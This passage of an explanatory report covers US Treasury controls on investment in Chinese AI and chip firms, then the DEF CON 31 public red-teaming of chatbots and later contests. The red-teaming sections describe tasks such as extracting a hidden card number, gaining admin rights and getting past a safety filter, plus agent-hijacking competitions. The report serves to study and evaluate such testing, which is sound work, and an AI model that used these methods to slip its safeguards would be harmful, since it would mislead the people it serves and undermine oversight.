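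Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, reported in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) that the reason for dropping the compute limits was that AI is advancing too fast for any single number to identify the advanced models. That explains why the Treasury would abandon the old limits, but it is a weaker argument for banning everything below them. A badly placed limit does not make Company A's small model more dangerous. The ban would cover the commercial systems that the Treasury had deliberately excluded two years earlier.

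According to Rhodium Group, the new definition includes anything that runs on a model, from software agents to industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. It would clearly cover the developers of the chatbots that China's regulator has approved. Read literally, it could also cover companies outside the technology industry, such as an insurer that trains a chatbot for its customers.

The proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). It is not retroactive, so the fund could still invest in A, or in B with a report, if it completed the deals before the rule took effect.

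### Benchmark and Manus

An investment by the American venture capital firm Benchmark in Manus exposed weaknesses in the current rule. Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins, makes an AI agent, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. By May 2025 the Treasury was reviewing the deal. Rhodium Group reported that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore.

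One difficulty is that the rule depends partly on a company's location. It covers a company that is incorporated or has its headquarters in China, or whose managers direct the business from there. A company can move its incorporation, headquarters and managers abroad while its engineers stay in China. It remains covered if Chinese citizens or firms own at least half of it, but their stake can fall below half as a start-up grows and sells shares to new investors.

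The other difficulty is the meaning of "develop". Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models. A company can build a valuable agent on someone else's model without redesigning or substantially modifying it, but under the current rule the company counts as a developer only if it makes a change of that kind.

The 2026 proposal addresses both points. A company's location would depend on where it does its main business, regardless of its formal headquarters, and the rules would cover companies under Chinese "control or direction" even without majority ownership. The proposal's definition of an AI system includes agents. Rhodium Group thinks the change on location is probably meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus case. A start-up might still escape the rules by moving its staff and owners out of China as well as its registration, but that would be much more expensive.

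### What the figures show

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the proposal, reports about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months, or about 57 a year. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and concerned chips and AI.

The best comparison for the years before the rule is the Treasury's count of around 318 deals by 180 US investors in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies from about 2021 to 2023, an average of 106 a year. The count came from PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, and the Treasury regarded it as a minimum.

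The PitchBook count and the notifications cover different deals, so comparing them does not show that the rule cut investment by half. The PitchBook count includes deals that would now be prohibited, and deals with small AI developers that nobody has to report. The notifications leave out both, as well as any deals that investors should have reported but didn't. The Treasury said it had been watching for investments that were potentially prohibited or unreported, but did not say how many it had found. The 100 notifications show that Americans were still financing Chinese chip and AI companies under the new rule, and that the government now learns about some deals it might otherwise have missed.

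Estimates of the total invested are even less certain. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the White House in August 2023 with estimates that Americans had invested more than $200 billion in Chinese firms with military ties. CSIS thought the figure nearly impossible to confirm with the available data.

In July 2026 the Treasury fined a US-based company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. The fine was more than twice the investment, which gives investors a reason to report even small deals. But the program is small. According to Skadden's *US Treasury's ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), Congress had authorised up to $150 million for it, while the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff.

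### Objections to the rule

American business groups worry that foreign companies will replace American ones in China. The Treasury conceded in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not US allies, might replace Americans in prohibited deals, and said it could not estimate how many would. The order's emphasis on intangible benefits partly answers this worry, because a Chinese company can replace $5 million more easily than it can replace a leading American fund's contacts and reputation. This argument is plausible for a young start-up but less convincing for an established company that already has customers, staff and a reputation.

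The United States has asked its allies to adopt similar rules. The G7 leaders agreed in May 2023 that measures on outbound investment "could be important", and the European Union began considering its own program. CSIS found EU member states reluctant to hand such powers to Brussels. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners harder if the 2026 proposal takes effect, because a wider ban would leave more deals to foreign competitors.

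Others doubted that there was much investment left to stop. Foreign direct investment in China was already falling steeply when Biden signed the order, and CSIS judged that the order would cover few deals and that America's effect on Chinese AI development was "minimal". Any later fall is therefore hard to attribute to the rule. CSIS still supported it as a way to reduce risk and fill a gap in the government's powers. The rule could also deter investors if Chinese AI companies become attractive again, but nobody can count the deals it prevents.

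Some members of Congress criticise the exception for passive investment from the opposite side, arguing that American holdings of listed shares also support Chinese companies in strategic sectors. The Treasury replies that it is targeting investments likely to bring both capital and intangible benefits. Someone who buys a few listed shares from another shareholder gives the company neither money nor advice. But large-scale buying raises the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. The exception makes sense if the main concern is expertise, but much less sense if the aim is to deny Chinese companies capital.

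Compliance seems to be a smaller problem. The Treasury put the direct cost at $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year for 318 deals, or about $13,000 to $29,000 each. One commenter had said, without providing data, that the true impact would be at least ten times an earlier, lower estimate. A large venture capital deal could absorb even ten times the Treasury's figure, though a $100,000 investment could not.

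### China's response

China's commerce ministry objected the day after the order and reserved the right to take countermeasures. China had answered earlier American restrictions by banning the US company Micron's chips from critical infrastructure in May 2023 and, in July, by requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. CSIS expected a more cautious reaction this time, because China's economy was weak and a strong response might deter investors from other countries. By October 2026, according to Rhodium Group, China was building up outbound restrictions of its own.

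### The COINS Act and the next rule

Congress put the program into law on 18 December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the annual defence bill. The program no longer rests only on an emergency declared by the president, although the Act's provisions expire after seven years. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* that the Act still leaves the Treasury a good deal of freedom over the details.

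The Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. It also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries, though the Treasury says Venezuela does not currently meet the definition the department has proposed. The Treasury has used its freedom under the Act to propose banning investment in much of biotechnology, including companies that use biological systems to make medicines.

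Investors would also be able to ask the Treasury for confidential feedback on a proposed deal, according to Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025). Skadden expected the related procedure for advisory opinions to be narrow in practice.

Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, and the Act gives the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to issue a final rule. *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirmed that the existing rule stays in force until the new one takes effect. Until then, an American fund can still invest in a Chinese developer below the 10²⁵ limit if no other ban applies and the fund reports the deal where required.

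## The public test of chatbots at DEF CON 31

The third event, the Generative Red Team Challenge, ran from 11 to 13 August 2023 at the hacker conference DEF CON 31 in Las Vegas. Members of the public tried to make commercial chatbots fail. Eight companies supplied models voluntarily, and the White House backed the event, which placed no obligations on anyone.

### What red teaming means

Red teaming comes from military training, where it is used to find flaws in a plan, according to Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023). In computer security, a company typically hires hackers to attack its network or product in private. If they get in, they have usually found a specific fault that the company can reproduce and repair.

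Language models are harder to test this way. Testers attack them mostly by talking to them, and many of the failures they seek, such as a false statement or an insult, don't involve a break-in. The same request can also produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that people at DEF CON mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a model through prompts, the text a user types. Attacking the software around a model takes different skills, so CSET argued that neither kind of test can replace the other.

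### How the challenge came about

AI Village, a community of security and machine learning specialists, let visitors to DEF CON experiment with image generators in 2022. Its founder, Sven Cattell, wanted a bigger event the next year. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the plan nearly failed. After ChatGPT's release, people posted many examples of its mistakes on social media, and the AI companies' lawyers and press staff suspected the organisers of wanting to add more. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel.

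Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes wider access to AI, revived the plan and arranged a trial with college students at the SXSW festival in March. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter, agreed to oversee the design of the tasks, and her new nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, became the third organiser.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took an interest in the test. The administration announced the event on 4 May 2023, the day President Biden and Vice President Harris met leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to supply models, and Cohere and Meta joined later. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

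The White House did not run the test, but Alan Mislove, an official in its science office, wrote that the office gave the organisers technical help with the tasks. Its influence over the companies probably mattered more, since CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that persuading them to participate took White House involvement. The companies still required the organisers to hide which company had made each model and to wait six months before disclosing flaws. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

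### The design

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). The platform showed 21 tasks in random order, and participants chose which to attempt.

The organisers based the tasks on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from 2022. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, their slides of initial data, matches each task to one or more of the Blueprint's principles. Tasks included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, which tested privacy, and getting it to claim to be human, which tested the principle that people should know when they are dealing with an automated system. The remaining tasks mostly concerned safety and discrimination. No task covered the fifth principle, access to a human alternative, which would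 be hard to test in a conversation with a chatbot.

Participants who thought they had completed a task submitted the conversation. If it passed a first check, independent judges reviewed it and awarded points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Cattell had learned from a trial at Howard University in July that one person could do the first check but final grades needed several people, because some submissions depended on cultural knowledge that Cattell lacked.

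Judges could disagree about whether a model had failed. One task was to make a model call some group of people less valuable than others. A participant got a model to rank doctors above other professions. CyberScoop reported that some judges thought the model had merely described doctors' value to society. Chowdhury counted the answer as a failure because chance alone does not decide who becomes a doctor.

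### The results

The organisers counted 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. The message count, which they rounded up to 165,000, includes the models' replies, so people wrote about half of the messages. The organisers' transparency report of April 2024 gave the same number of participants and "over 17,000 conversations", according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

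Sources differ on the number of submissions. ITPro Today, republishing a Washington Post column on the report, described 2,702 submissions. The organisers' slides list 6,384 submissions and give 2,702 as the number accepted, which is probably right, since the slides define both terms. But the slides also give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, while 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%. The higher rate would fit if the organisers had left out about 430 submissions, perhaps because nobody had finished grading them.

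The table combines the slides' count of conversations with the success rates that ITPro Today took from the transparency report:

| What participants tried to obtain | Kind of failure | Conversations | Successful share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | False information | 1,668 | 76% |
| A made-up place described as real | False information | 1,069 | 61% |
| A false account of US law | False information | 435 | 45% |
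| A hidden credit card number | Privacy | 2,350 | More than half |
| Administrator rights at a fictitious company | Security | 1,378 | More than half |
| Unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias | Bias | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that one group is less valuable | Bias | 773 | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | Bias | 529 | 20% |

The third column shows only how popular each task was, because the percentages are not shares of the conversations and the slides don't break down the 6,384 submissions by task. Exact figures are available for one well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions, which failed in all 580 tries.

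Participants found it easier to get false statements out of the models than to make them break their own rules. The models often accepted a false claim in a question and elaborated on it. An ordinary user with a mistaken belief could cause the same failure by accident, so Chowdhury suggested that companies and regulators worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. The report also found that models usually matched the hostility of a user's messages without adding to it, and in a few cases reduced it.

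### What the rates measure

Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the 76% success rate in arithmetic largely measures how often the judges agreed with them, not how often the chatbots got sums wrong. Suppose 100 people attempt the task and a model answers 90 of them correctly. The other ten submit its mistakes, and the judges accept eight. The success rate is then 80%, although only eight of the 100 people succeeded.

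The 2,702 accepted submissions were 42% of all submissions and 15% of all conversations. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbots would fail in normal use, because participants were trying to make them fail.

The rates also depend on who took part and which tasks they chose. The winner, Stanford computer science student Cody Ho, succeeded 21 times out of 24, twice the average rate. If skilled people like Ho preferred the harder tasks, the results make those tasks look easier than they were.

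Combining the results of the eight models is also a problem because, according to the report, some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied systems with additional safety layers. If one model failed in 60% of attempts and another in 5%, an average would describe neither. The data did not identify the makers, so a customer could not use the results to choose the safest chatbot. A regulator could not use them to decide whether any model was safe enough, whereas China's later pre-release tests at least had a fixed number of questions and a pass mark.

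The test covered only text and allowed only 50 minutes for 21 tasks, so testers may have missed some flaws. An accepted submission is good evidence that a model produced a particular failure once, but not that it would do so regularly. The organisers took a similar view in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, saying that single examples can show testers where to look but aren't a proper evaluation of a model.

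### The dispute over public testing

The organisers argued that the public should take part because a crowd brings more perspectives than a company's handpicked team and uses chatbots more as ordinary people do (Iyengar, 2024, *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety*). SeedAI brought 220 community college students from 18 states. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company can't do red teaming on this scale internally.

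Some of the findings support this argument. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student whose first language is German, noticed that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English. Carlos Moreno, who runs a cultural nonprofit in Tulsa, asked about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flattering account that left out the politician's part in passing racist laws, an omission that a tester in California might well have missed.

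Critics objected that red teaming had no settled definition. During the event, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere, called it "super poorly defined" for language models. She later helped write the transparency report. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, argued that red teaming lacks structure and common standards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warned that it can become a performance. A company could truthfully advertise that thousands of people had attacked its chatbot without saying what they found or whether it had fixed anything.

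Later evidence supports the complaint about standards. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI system make 22,500 attacks on five models, changing only its instructions. The length of the instructions, how precisely they named a risk and whether they defined the harm all helped predict how many attacks succeeded. Human testers may respond differently, but rewording the DEF CON tasks could plausibly have changed the success rates without any change in the models. The organisers published their wording, so readers can at least see what the judges were grading.

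Humane Intelligence answered that public red teaming was no substitute for other safeguards. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues argued in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that company teams also have weaknesses, because developers choose which harms to look for and their testers are often too alike. Several of them, including Chowdhury, work for Humane Intelligence, which runs public exercises, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Their argument is a good reason to bring in outsiders, but it doesn't remove the risk of false assurance. At DEF CON the companies let outsiders test their models but did not allow a public comparison of the results.

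Public testing can also be hard on the testers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tried to draw out stereotypes about groups like their own, and said the work took a lot of effort and was considerably frustrating. The DEF CON organisers left out image generators partly because disturbing pictures affect people more than disturbing text does. They kept a therapist on call, but nobody asked for one.

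### How companies and government used the results

*DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the organisers gave data to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. They also planned to give the companies data for improving their models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies fixed anything as a result, because the data did not identify the models and the companies were updating their chatbots anyway.

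Mislove wrote in August 2023 that the event had shown that red teaming by outsiders was effective at finding novel risks. This conclusion came early, when the analysis had hardly begun. The main findings eventually published, such as poor arithmetic and invented facts, were already familiar. The event was stronger evidence that competing companies would submit to a shared test and that thousands of people could carry it out.

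In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most advanced models to red-team them and report the results to the government, which went further than the voluntary commitments of July. The transparency report on the event came out five months after the order, so the event probably did more to make red teaming familiar in Washington than to provide evidence for the requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

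Researchers also used the conversations. *STAR* (2024), a study of a more structured method with paid testers, included them among its datasets.

### The redesigned event of 2024

AI Village changed the format for DEF CON 32 in August 2024. Participants tested one model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and looked for "flaws", meaning behavior that significantly contradicted the model's published documentation. They had to show that a failure was likely to recur. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) states that 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

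Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually for showing only a single example of a known kind of failure. On the first day, they began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic flaws. Participants responded with so many examples of getting past the safety filter that reviewers stopped paying the $50 prize for these the same evening. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to document systematic failures and earned $2,350.

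The new format produced information that a developer could act on. For example, reviewers checking reports discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter in a more permissive way than intended. But the format demanded more of participants, and the event drew fewer than a quarter as many people as the 2023 one. The format also needed a developer willing to publish clear claims about its model and let strangers try to disprove them.

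### Testing since then

Humane Intelligence took public testing to other settings. In autumn 2024 it enrolled 457 US residents in an online exercise with a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test meal-planning, travel and film-guide assistants. Thirty of the highest scorers then tested office software at a security conference in October. Singapore's government held an exercise on cultural bias with participants from nine Asian countries. It repeated the event in 2026 with more than 80 people from 14 countries, this time to test whether apps would leak protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reported that apps leaked data sooner in languages their developers had not tuned them for, a weakness similar to the one Haupt noticed in Las Vegas.

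By 2025, government institutes were helping to run much larger competitions. The UK AI Security Institute funded a month-long contest on a platform run by the company Gray Swan, and judged it alongside its US counterpart. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 of those attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. The contest targeted AI agents, and its prizes totaled $171,800.

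The US institute, part of NIST, also helped to analyse a Gray Swan competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. Participants succeeded against all 13 models at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported large differences between models and found that more capable models were not consistently more secure. The 2023 organisers' agreements had ruled out such comparisons.

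Companies also pay testers directly. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), researchers assigned 127 remote workers to attack versions of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. The workers succeeded in 36% of 271 assignments against the ordinary model and 12% of 265 against a version trained to resist such attacks. Because the researchers assigned the tasks and counted failed attempts, these rates are much better evidence about the models than the DEF CON figures are. But the public has no say in what these studies test or whether anyone publishes the results.

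Government institutes and paid testers therefore now do much more of the testing that compares models, while the events open to everyone have become smaller. AI Village announced a third edition of its challenge in 2025, under the slogan "AI red teaming is broken", and later planned to run it online.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a Pentagon competition that opened the same week as the 2023 event, AI systems searched for flaws instead of being tested for them. At the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million.
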